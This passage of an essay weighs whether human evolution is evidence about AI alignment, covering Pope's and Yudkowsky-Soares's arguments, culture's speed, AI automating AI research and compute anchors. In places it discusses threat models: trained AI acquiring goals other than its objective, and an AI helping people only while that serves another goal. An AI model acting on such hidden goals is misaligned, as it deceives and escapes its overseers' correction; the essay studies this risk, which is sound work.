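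## Is human indifference to genetic fitness evidence about AI trained by gradient descent?

Most people who use contraception know how reproduction works and aren't troubled that they pass on fewer genes as a result. The standard comparison treats this as a case of a trained system that behaved well in its training conditions and then failed in new ones. Pope thinks this misdescribes what happened to humans, and that a correct description tells us very little about a language model. One of his arguments is about what changed between ancestral and modern environments, and the other is about which ideas our ancestors could have had.

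### Two training runs

Strictly speaking, misgeneralisation happens to a single trained system, such as the maze agent that walked to a red object instead of a blue door. But someone born in a city in 1990 is a new learner rather than a forager who has moved there. Her brain formed in the city and learned from its supermarkets, schools and television, using inherited reward circuitry. What her forager ancestors learned reached her only through culture. In Pope's terms, the forager and the city-dweller are two training runs of the same kind of learner on different data.

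Comparing foragers with city-dwellers shows how much the product of training changes when the data change, but developers usually want to know whether a model that behaved well in testing will keep behaving well after release. Pope expects two separately trained systems to differ more than a single system does across two kinds of input. If he is right, anyone who uses the gap between foragers and city-dwellers to predict a released model's behaviour will be too pessimistic.

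His description fits some people better than others. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many of the women who took it had grown up without it. They had done much of their learning before the pill arrived, so their case looks more like a trained system in new surroundings. But they already wanted sex without pregnancy, or a smaller family, and the pill gave them a better way to get it. They didn't stop pursuing genetic fitness in 1960, because they hadn't been pursuing it before.

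### Honey, roots and a sweetener

A small example with three foods separates the cases.

| Food | Sweetness | Starch | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roots | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sweetener (arrives later) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

An outer loop chooses what a learner will find rewarding, and its only options are sweetness and starch. The learner then tries the foods and settles on the one that gives it the most reward. Before the sweetener arrives, the results are:

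reward sweetness → the learner eats honey → 1 calorie

reward starch → the learner eats roots → 0.4 calories

The outer loop scores learners on calories, so it selects a reward for sweetness. That reward stays the same when a calorie-free sweetener is introduced. How the learner then behaves depends on when it learns.

| Learner | What it does | Calories | Closest counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
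| Fresh: begins learning after the sweetener arrives | Tries all three foods and settles on the sweetener | 0 | People born into the modern world; a new model that developers train from scratch on new data with an old reward function |
| Frozen: stopped learning before the sweetener arrived | Goes on eating honey | 1 | A released language model with fixed weights |
| Continuing: learned before and goes on learning | Eats honey, then drifts to the sweetener once it has tried it | 1, falling to 0 | An adult who moves somewhere with cheap sweets; a model that developers keep training on users' feedback |

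The drift can be quick. Suppose the continuing learner keeps an estimate of each food's reward, and each time it eats a food, it moves that food's estimate a fifth of the way towards the reward it received. The estimates start at 1 for honey and 0 for the untried sweetener. After *n* helpings of sweetener, each with a reward of 1.5, the sweetener's estimate is 1.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ). This is 0.89 after four helpings and 1.01 after five, so the learner prefers the sweetener from then on. If it never tries the sweetener, it stays with honey.

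The frozen learner is safe only if it learned the right policy. "Eat honey" and "eat the sweetest food here" lead to identical meals as long as honey is the sweetest food around. If a sweeter, calorie-free sweetener is introduced, a frozen learner with the second policy will choose it and get no calories, provided it can recognise sweetness in advance. It will do this even though it was never rewarded for eating the sweetener. This is the same failure as in the red door example, and the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares fear in a released AI. We can't infer from the modern diet how common it is, because people who grew up with sweeteners are fresh learners.

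The fresh learner does badly here because its reward depends on sweetness. If the outer loop had been able to reward calories, the fresh learner would have tried the sweetener, got no reward and gone back to honey. Similarly, a new agent trained to reach doors in mazes with blue doors would do better there than the old agent that had seen only red ones. So Pope's rule that separate training runs diverge more than a single trained system isn't universal, because it depends on whether the reward is still a good guide under the new conditions.

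Pope explains people's liking for ice cream in the same way. When someone eats it, innate circuits produce a reward that makes her more likely to seek it out again. For AI, he concludes that a learner rewarded for something will tend to do similar things later, which nobody disputes. Yudkowsky had already given much the same account of chocolate in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He describes taste buds as adapted to a life of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but now operating among cheap chocolate and constant advertising. He and Pope disagree about what this account implies for AI.

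Mowshowitz accepts that treating modern humans as fresh learners would explain why they differ from their ancestors, but in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* he says he doesn't find the parallel heartening. If a system's values depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, he takes little comfort in developers training a series of more capable systems, each with new data and techniques. Pope found this baffling and asked where else a system's values could come from. He argued that programmers choose the data and training conditions that produce the values.

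Pope is right that this dependence is no surprise, but Mowshowitz's worry applies to ordinary AI development. Companies often replace their models, and each replacement trained from scratch is another fresh learner. Tests on the old model are weaker evidence about the new one than they would be if the weights had stayed the same. The human case gives a reason to repeat the tests for each new model, though developers would have that reason without it.

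### The idea that no ancestor had

In the example, the outer loop couldn't reward calories because the learners had no way to detect them. Pope also argues that evolution was in the same position with fitness itself. Nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness until biologists worked it out in the twentieth century. No gene could have made its carriers value an idea they didn't have, so selection had no such gene to favour. It could favour reward circuitry that led people to value things they did know about, such as food, sex, allies and babies.

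Pope thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if the same circuitry also made people value genetic fitness once they learned what it was. He compares this to getting a plane to land at a particular airport when you control only the shape of its fuselage at take-off and don't know where the airport is.

Developers train language models on a great deal of text about what people value before they train them with rewards. The network therefore already contains some representation of human values when reward training starts, and gradient descent can adjust the weights that hold it. Turner's argument about the genome adds to the contrast with evolution, because even if foragers had understood fitness, their genes might have had no way to locate the idea in the brain.

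A participant in an online discussion of this argument raised grandchildren as a difficult case for it. Foragers knew what a grandchild was, and a desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have tracked fitness much more closely than a desire for sweets or status does. Yet selection did not make it our main motive. The participant reported feeling somewhat better about having a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse about having a hundred, and said that a liking for books guided their daily behaviour far more than any thought of descendants.

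Their opponent replied that having the concept is only the first of several requirements. People must also sometimes want the thing and plan how to get it, and they must carry out those plans successfully. Genes must be able to strengthen or weaken this tendency. The desire for grandchildren could have failed at any of the later steps. For example, working out how a friendship today will affect the number of one's grandchildren may have taken more thought than it was worth.

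The grandchildren case weakens Pope's argument, because it shows that an animal can have a useful concept without selection making it one of the animal's main motives. By the same reasoning, a model could understand human values thoroughly without being moved by them. But some of the obstacles to a desire for grandchildren may be smaller in AI training. The participant who raised the case granted that a network's weights are much closer to its concepts than genes are to a person's thoughts. They still expected training on human feedback to produce unreliable substitutes for the intended goal, much like the human substitutes for fitness, though perhaps a little closer to the target. Pope's argument therefore removes one reason to expect AI to turn out as humans did, but it doesn't show that training will succeed.

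### Does the human outcome support a general law?

Yudkowsky and Soares can grant many of these differences, because they think the lesson concerns outer optimisation in general. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky described the basic discovery as optimising for one thing on the outside and getting a different thing on the inside. On this view, the comparison holds because natural selection and gradient descent both search for something that scores well and can both produce an intelligence, even if they work at different levels and by different methods.

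In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis, a pessimist admits in reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He argues that the differences don't change the lesson, because evolution is our only example of an outer search producing general intelligence.

The dialogue's optimist answers that evolution gives very sparse feedback, based only on which genes become more common, so the motives it produces depend on many chance details of ancestral life. Developers can show a network billions of examples of the output they expect for a given input, which rules out far more of the alternatives. She also doubts that human motives were so unpredictable. She thinks aliens who had watched early humans could have guessed that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies.

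Both characters agree that a search sometimes finds exactly what it selects for. Their example is remainder arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as the hours do on a clock. The pessimist expects the shortest program that does such sums correctly for all numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) to work for larger numbers too. He says that this is a fact about one set of training data, one test and one method of search. By the same reasoning, the human outcome is a fact about one set of conditions, one change in them and one method of search, so he needs a further argument to extend it to gradient descent.

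He also mentions failures in animal breeding. Selecting insects for smaller subpopulations led them to eat larvae instead of limiting their breeding, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. These results show that selection can surprise the people who use it, but the animals did meet the breeders' criterion, whereas people who limit their families do worse on evolution's criterion, genetic fitness. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the danger of choosing the wrong measure than about animals failing to meet a criterion.

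How much the human case supports a general law can be put in the odds form that Pope used for the sudden growth of human abilities. Let L be the claim that outer searches generally produce minds with goals other than the search's own criterion. Observing that people don't pursue fitness multiplies the odds of L by this ratio:

P(people don't pursue fitness, given L) / P(people don't pursue fitness, given no L)

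The ratio's numerator is close to one. To estimate the denominator, Pope considers a world in which learners do what their rewards train them to do. (He thinks this is not quite true of real learners, but much closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong believe.) In such a world, AI trained with suitable rewards would turn out fine. People would still drift away from fitness, because selection sets only the learning process and its rewards, and each generation learns from different data. The fresh learner above, for example, did what its reward taught it and still ended up with 0 calories.

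If this nested structure would have produced the human outcome on its own, the bottom of the ratio is also close to one, and the outcome hardly supports L. The table shows how much the support for L depends on the bottom of the ratio, assuming a 50 per cent chance of L beforehand and 0.99 for the top.

| Chance that people wouldn't pursue fitness if L were false | Ratio | New probability of L |
|---|---|---|
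| 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 91% |

Even in the top row, the human outcome raises the probability of L by about a percentage point, which is consistent with Mowshowitz's point that it must count for something. The increase would be large only if a search over genomes, working through rewards for things foragers could see and taste, had a good chance of producing people devoted to fitness. Neither the sweetener example nor the grandchildren example makes that look likely, so the top row seems closest to the truth.

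The ratio affects only how much weight the human case carries as evidence. It doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim that training leaves a slightly wrong goal unchanged whenever that goal produces the right behaviour, because the claim doesn't depend on human history. The human case also still shows that a search can produce an intelligence with goals other than the search's objective, but nobody in this debate denies that. Pope thinks a network almost never comes to want its training objective for its own sake.

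### Have people really abandoned fitness?

Several writers dispute that humans are indifferent to genetic fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares defends the claim with imaginary offers. One would replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanical reasoning system that finds safe, well-stocked places to live more efficiently, while leaving you just as attractive to mates. Another would kill you now and replace you with a being that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. A true fitness maximiser would eagerly accept the second offer, but most people would find it abhorrent. Soares adds that loving parents would probably still love their children if the children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind.

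A commenter objected that such questions can't reveal what a mind is optimising for, because the answer has consequences. Saying yes to strange offers would damage a person's prospects in our society, so a secret fitness maximiser would also say no. Another commenter replied that we can ask ourselves the question in private. This reply seems good enough for conscious motives, but it can't rule out a deeper tendency that introspection doesn't reach.

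*Deprecated*, a rebuttal whose author later marked it as superseded, argued that some humans do maximise fitness. It counts people who pursue a target through rough substitutes, or who fail to carry out the best plan, as mediocre maximisers. Its author ended up confused about what a maximiser is, and with a definition that loose, it is hard to say who isn't one. A good deal of biology supports Soares's narrower claim. According to a comment on his post, evolutionary psychologists in the late 1980s explicitly rejected the idea that animals decide by maximising fitness, and proposed instead that animals have separate adaptations for food, mates, offspring and other things that used to correlate with fitness.

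Kaj Sotala attacks the other half of the observation, that evolution selected humans for fitness in the first place. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 of a variant for dark wings, lets only the moths that look pale enough breed, and gets 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones among the next generation's genes. The fitness of each variant is the number of copies it leaves per original copy:

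pale: 5,400 / 120 = 45

dark: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

Suppose a breeder lets pale moths reproduce more than dark ones. The breeder is selecting for pale wings, and it would be odd to call this selecting for fitness, since the fitness figures only measure how strong the selection is. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the dark moths. In England, factory soot made dark wings better camouflage, and cleaner air later favoured pale wings again. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for a changing collection of traits, whereas developers can train an AI for the same thing throughout.

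One reply is that a breeder chooses a colour first and then arranges for pale moths to reproduce, whereas in nature the surroundings determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the favoured colour follows from that. On this view, survival and reproduction describe the target of natural selection better than any particular colour does. The critic also pointed out that changing targets are familiar in machine learning. When a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself, a tactic that wins early stops earning reward once its opponents learn to counter it.

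Sotala also thinks the story about contraception exaggerates how much people have changed. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, partly by infanticide. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers tended to want more children, who could soon do useful work. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority had or wanted them. In his account, people evolved to weigh children against other things and still do so in much the same way. He reads human history as weak evidence that an AI's values would survive a growth in its abilities.

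But old motives can produce new behaviour. The same critic gives the example of smallpox. For most of history nobody could have eradicated a disease, and few people would have thought of trying. Then, within a very short time by evolutionary standards, people developed vaccines, built international organisations and wiped smallpox out. The curiosity, altruism and fear of death that motivated them were ancient. Likewise, an AI could help people because doing so serves some other goal, and stop when it no longer does, without acquiring a new motive.

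Sotala agreed with a weak version of the argument from evolution, that behaviour can stop serving its original purpose when conditions change. He rejected the stronger claim that we should expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from its intended goal that it becomes practically unrecognisable. His critic thought the weak version was enough to make the case for AI risk. We can't use human history to decide between them, because it doesn't show how far an AI's behaviour would depart from what its developers intended.

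In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. He scores humans above 10,000 on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1. He argues that if intelligence regularly led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders had died out, but we have found none. He considers human evolution an example of alignment success, regardless of people's motives for having children.

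A critic in the comments answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of total numbers. Suppose gene A helps its carriers to have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but every copy slightly reduces everyone's offspring. Gene A will spread even if the species shrinks towards extinction. Cannell thinks a measure that counts this as a success must be wrong, and that selection also acts between groups and species. His critic replied that competition within a species accounts for the vast majority of selection. By the relative measure, people who could raise six children and choose to raise one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

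Selection may eventually correct this. Groups that have more children will make up a larger share of later generations, and if part of the difference is genetic, a stronger desire for children could spread. Mowshowitz notes that in the past, cultures that were bad at reproducing, such as monastic ones, limited their own size. He thinks this check worked better when culture changed slowly and now lags behind cultural change.

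Cannell measures human numbers, which have grown enormously, while his critic looks at whether people try to leave as many copies of their genes as they can, which most don't. The right measure for a comparison with AI depends on which outcome we fear. Cannell is concerned with extinction, which he scores as zero, and humans are far from zero. Soares's bolder claim is about a future run by minds that care about goodness only as much as we care about genes. A large human population doesn't refute that claim, because it was a by-product of hunger, sex, parental love and better farming, and these could stop leading to gene-copying as technology advances.

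The two-training-runs argument also undercuts the hope that Sotala and Cannell draw from human history. Parents have gone on loving their children through enormous changes in how people live, but each generation learned that love anew, from reward circuitry that had hardly changed. A released model has to keep the values it has already learned when conditions change, and the persistence of parental love doesn't show whether it will.

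## Does the comparison with architecture search change forecasts of AI capability?

Soares's sharp left turn is partly a forecast about speed, since he expects an AI's abilities to leap as human abilities did. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people accumulate learning that had previously been lost with each generation. The size of the leap this can explain depends on how much learning was being lost, which Pope estimates.

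### The culture calculation

The calculation starts from Pope's figure of two brain updates per second, or about 1.26 billion in a 20-year generation, for each step that selection takes. He then supposes that culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns:

1.26 billion / 10,000 = 126,000

He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

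This treats one preserved brain update as worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope partly says so, since he thinks a brain update probably accumulates more information than a generational one, but he doesn't measure either. Both can be expressed in bits. If a brain update adds *b* bits and a generation of selection adds *s* bits, then

speed of culture / speed of evolution = 126,000 × b / s

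Biologists have published limits on *s*, and there are rough estimates from which to work out *b*.

### How much does selection add in a generation?

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a very low limit, which he first derived in 1995, on how much information selection can add. Selection adds information only because some of the young reproduce and others don't. If each pair of parents has N young, he puts the long-term limit at about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four young and two bits for eight. The brain has to share this with the immune system, the muscles and every other part of the body, so he expects it to get less than one bit per generation.

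Actual rates would be even lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20 per cent more offspring. It evolves in ten stages of 4 bits, and each stage needs about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

The physicist David MacKay had reached a far higher limit. In his model, sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, and an animal's fitness is the number of good genes it has. The population can then gain about √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome in bits. Worden takes G to be about 10⁸ for humans, which gives 10,000 bits. He rejects the model because the effects of genes don't simply add up. For example, a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing. This is a reasonable objection,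 but Worden is defending his own result, and he admits that his 1995 proof was not rigorous.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound. In a sexual species, the gain per generation can't exceed 2 × N × C, where N is now the size of the population and C measures how much its members differ in fitness. They trace the one-bit limits to earlier models that left out chance. Selection gains much more for the same differences in fitness when it acts weakly on many genes at once. Their example for humans uses an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03:

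2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

At this rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

Researchers have not settled what to count when measuring the information that natural selection creates. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a model in which the effect of every DNA base depends on all the others. A population with 5 million bases stops adapting after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would reduce fitness. Counting every base that selection now protects gives 10 million bits, although selection altered only about 17 bases. Real genes interact less than the bases in this model but more than MacKay assumed.

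### How much does a person learn?

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an adult English speaker has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, mostly word meanings. That is nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. At two updates per second, it is only about 0.01 bits per update, though people also learn a great deal besides language.

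A survey by Zheng and Meister gives a much more generous figure. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they found that information flows at about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing, perception and memory. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this figure as contested. The figure also measures information that affects how someone performs a task, not information they still have years later. If people took in information at this rate even while asleep, and retained all of it, they would learn 5 bits per update, or 6.3 billion bits in 20 years.

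The table shows how many times faster than evolution culture would be on each assumption, if it preserves one part in 10,000.

| Gain from selection per generation | A person learns 12.5 million bits (language only) | A person learns 6.3 billion bits (10 per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (Worden's limit for four young) | 1,250 | 630,000 |
| 600 bits (Hledík and colleagues' example) | 2 | 1,050 |
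| 10,000 bits (MacKay's model) | 0.1 | 63 |

This range includes Pope's 100,000, but also 2 and 1,000. Culture exceeds selection in every case except the one that combines the most generous model of selection with a person who learns only language.

The figure of one part in 10,000 is a guess, and it doesn't separate passing on existing knowledge from adding new knowledge. A child who learns her parents' language acquires millions of bits, and culture passes on nearly all of them, but the community knows no more than it did before. Most of what any one person learns is already known to others, so it doesn't add to the total. The calculation also counts only one brain, although the discoveries of many people add together. These two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and nobody knows how large either is.

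History supports the direction of Pope's claim better than the arithmetic does. People went from stone tools to spacecraft while their genes changed comparatively little, so culture can clearly outpace selection, but there is no good reason to trust the figure of 100,000.

### Does AI development have a similar reserve?

Pope argues that AI development has no large store of wasted learning waiting for someone to release it. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each also gets far more compute than the one before. Suppose every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor. All the earlier models together then used

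1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … ≈ 11%

of the newest one's compute. Even if developers could recover everything those models had learned, it would be like making the latest training run 11 per cent longer. With a threefold increase each time, the figure is 50 per cent. Counting experiments as well, on which OpenAI spent about nine times as much as on final runs in 2024, might make the reserve roughly tenfold. Pope was describing a reserve of about a billionfold in the human case.

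Pope also thinks our ancestors' brains improved smoothly as they became larger or more efficient, and that only the accumulation of collective knowledge was sudden. On this account, forecasters should expect AI capabilities to improve smoothly as models get larger.

An AI model loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends, much as an animal loses what it learned when it dies. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, cited this in 2023 as an obvious inefficiency. A widely used model loses the lessons of an enormous number of conversations, though many of these lessons are repetitive because thousands of users explain the same things. Written notes and continued training already recover some of them, so any further gain in capability may come gradually. Pope's arithmetic about training runs leaves out this possible gain, and nobody has measured it.

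Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, explains the human jump differently but reaches a similar forecast. He argues that for most of evolutionary history, selection didn't favour the ability to build a technological civilisation. Progress looks steady if we measure it from when selection began to favour the relevant abilities. Developers are always trying to make AI useful, so he sees no reason to expect a comparable change in what AI is selected for. One response is that animals could keep improving at learning on their own for a long time, then gain a lot at once when they start learning from each other. This would again produce the sudden release in Pope's account, but it requires two abilities that are worth little separately and a great deal together.

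### Do we know why human culture took off?

Kulveit considers Pope's version of human history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Long before humans existed, animals passed on more than their genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers transmit hormones and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex. If passing on learned skills was so valuable and monkeys already had the neurons for it, he finds it suspicious that they didn't take advantage of it.

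Pope answers that these channels are saturated. Suppose selection adds *s* units of useful information per generation, and parents can teach their young a fixed amount, *c*. After *n* generations, the total is

fixed channel: s × n + c

growing culture: (s + k) × n

where *k* is what each generation adds to the store of knowledge. Teaching through a fixed channel gives every generation the same head start, whereas a growing culture makes progress itself faster. A participant in the discussion offered Neanderthals as an example, claiming that their stone tools stayed functionally the same for about half a million years. If so, Neanderthal parents were teaching their children, but the knowledge had stopped growing.

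This deals with the beavers but doesn't explain why the human channel stopped being saturated. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* notes in its discussion of Kulveit that there is no consensus on whether the decisive change was symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures. The dates don't help much either. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, spread out of Africa around 55,000 years ago and took up farming only around 12,000 years ago, so either the ability to build up knowledge came late or it took a very long time to have much effect.

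Kulveit warns against inferring what caused human culture from what people are like today. Human children learn far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but this may be a result of culture, since human genes have been adapting to it for perhaps ten thousand generations. Similarly, chihuahuas are much more harmless than wolves, but this doesn't show that their ancestors were unusually harmless before domestication.

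He suggests that culture was a second evolutionary search, in which ideas rather than genes varied and spread. One particular discovery could have started this search. In his imaginary example, anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits casts a spell and has 50 per cent more surviving offspring. People in that world might be well able to teach their children but gain little from it until somebody discovers the string.

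A calculation by Worden shows why the discovery would have to be cultural. In a breeding population of about 10,000, the chance that someone is born with a particular new piece of brain design that takes 24 bits to specify is about 1 in 2,000. For 128 bits, the chance is effectively zero. This limit doesn't apply to people who experiment and copy one another, because they don't search by random mutation.

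If one small invention set off the human jump, an AI might also cross a threshold suddenly, even without a billionfold reserve. Kulveit doesn't predict this, and like Pope, he distrusts strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden jumps. But Pope's case depends on the claim that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress. Kulveit objects that we don't understand the mechanism, and he seems right. Pope has described one mechanism that could have produced the jump and that AI mostly lacks, but he hasn't shown that nothing else was involved.

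### Two routes to fast progress

Pope doesn't rule out a rapid rise in AI capabilities. He thinks AI systems could cause one by doing AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more to it than people do. They could also cause one by gathering their own training data. For example, a system that set out to improve at bioengineering might run experiments and analyse the results much faster than human scientists can.

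Pope expects either route to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release an optimiser many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects the gains to be less general. In his account, people became good at so many things because science kept widening the range of what they could learn from, and no small change to the brain would have had that effect. An AI would likewise need new data from each new field.

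Developers can study both routes in existing systems. Pope proposes applying a method for making models behave well and a recent capability advance to the same model, then checking whether the advance weakens the method. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, which makes 88 pairs, and expects ordinary engineering to fix most conflicts. His main exception is methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He considers the data route riskier than the research route, because a model that keeps training on data it has chosen or written could gradually move away from human values.

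Mowshowitz replied that both routes look very much like culture. AI systems that improve AI training are like people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that gather data are like people who prepare lessons for their children. He also saw no reason for the jump to be small. A system that could do a researcher's job could work faster than a person, and in many copies at once. Even if it took over one role at a time, he would expect the whole change to take a few years, which is sharp compared with the millennia that the change to agriculture took and the centuries that industrialization took.

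Pope granted that data gathering moderately resembles culture, but thought AI research resembles it only slightly. People have never been able to redesign their own brains, so human history contains no feedback loop of that kind. He added that fast progress alone wouldn't be a sharp left turn.

Their disagreement about the likeness to culture matters less than it seems, because we can't use the likeness to estimate how fast AI would improve. Human culture took tens of thousands of years to produce a steam engine. How fast AI systems could improve AI depends on how much of the research they can do and what slows down the rest, and we can investigate both without the comparison.

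Byrnes replies that knowledge grows only if something generates new ideas, something selects the good ones, and the results accumulate without a fixed limit. In genetic evolution, mutation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance fill these roles, as conjectures, tests and libraries do in science. Byrnes objects that Pope deals with only one of the three. The most serious gap for a forecast is selection, because the culture calculation has no term for whether the preserved knowledge is any good, so a society that handed down ever more elaborate astrology would score very well.

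Pope discussed selection in his reply to Mowshowitz. A model produces many answers, a checker keeps the good ones, and developers train the next model on those. They can repeat this for as long as the checker reliably distinguishes better answers from worse ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and gets 100 right. If the checker keeps all 100 but also lets through 5 per cent of the 900 wrong answers, it adds 45 wrong answers, and nearly a third of the new training data is wrong.

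This kind of self-improvement produces large gains in chess and formal proof, because the rules of chess determine who won and software can verify a proof. Pope thinks most important fields have no comparable way to check results, since a quick and reliable way to pick the better of two scientific theories would already have transformed the world. AI research can check some results quickly. An engineer can soon measure whether a change makes a small model's loss fall faster, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

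### How much does AI contribute to AI research?

By 2026, AI companies were reporting substantial contributions from their own models. Such reports need checking against measured results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks for which they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

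Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. People may still decide what to build and whether the result is any good, so this doesn't show that Claude did 80 per cent of the research. The company's R&D Automation Index is meant to address that broader question. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

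A large contribution from AI need not double the pace. If AI instantly does a share *a* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and the rest takes as long as before, the pace rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*), so it doubles only when *a* reaches one half.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
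| 99% | 100 times |

Anthropic's index doesn't measure shares of time, so the first row is only an illustration. The real gain could be larger if AI also speeds up people's remaining work, or smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. But automation probably changes the pace only modestly until it covers most of the work, after which each further step changes it a lot. This fits both the kink that Pope expects and Mowshowitz's picture of AI taking over one role after another.

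Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the remaining work includes much of the selection. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they are consistent with Byrnes's point that generating work is only part of progress.

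None of these measurements shows a jump like the one in human history, but they don't yet test Pope's forecast against Mowshowitz's. Both expect the large effects to come when AI does most of the research, and 26 per cent is well short of that. Because the index rose within six months, the test will probably come soon.

### Which comparison should compute forecasts use?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report that estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological "anchors", measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP, the equivalent of a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the total computation in all animals'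 nervous systems from the earliest ones to modern humans. The genome anchor is roughly 10³³ FLOP, the compute needed to train a network that has about as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes and gets feedback about as rarely as evolution does.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025.

| Anchor | FLOP | Comparison that favours it | Beside Grok 4's training |
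|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | Outer-loop | 500 times less |
| Genome | 10³³ | Standard | 2 million times more |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | Standard | 200 trillion times more |

The standard comparison assumes that gradient descent must accomplish what evolution did, so the relevant estimate is how much computation evolution used. Comparing evolution with architecture and hyperparameter search instead treats training as the counterpart of learning within a lifetime, and the engineers' design work as the counterpart of evolution. This comparison also counts against the genome anchor, which treats the genome as if it were what the learner had learned, when it is a description of the learner.

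The largest training runs had used about 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2021, roughly a human lifetime's worth of compute, without producing transformative AI. That much compute was therefore not enough with the methods of the time. This is consistent with the outer-loop comparison, because the lifetime anchor leaves out the compute needed to find a set-up that learns as well as a brain does. Engineers with good ideas might find one using little compute, but a blind search could require far more than any training run.

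The evolution anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 10 per cent, is often taken as an upper limit on the computation needed, since evolution did produce intelligence. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no observers. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the same amount of search would usually succeed. Complex learning did evolve separately in several groups of animals, which suggests that at least this step isn't extraordinarily hard.

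## If lifetime learning corresponds to AI training, what does human learning predict about AI values?

If training an AI corresponds to one person's learning, the human evidence about AI values has to come from how people acquire their own values. That evidence is mixed, because people grow up to love their friends and keep promises, but some of them also become addicted to nicotine. Both outcomes come from a brain that learns from reward, so any forecast of AI values depends on how reward changes a learner.

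### How reward shapes values

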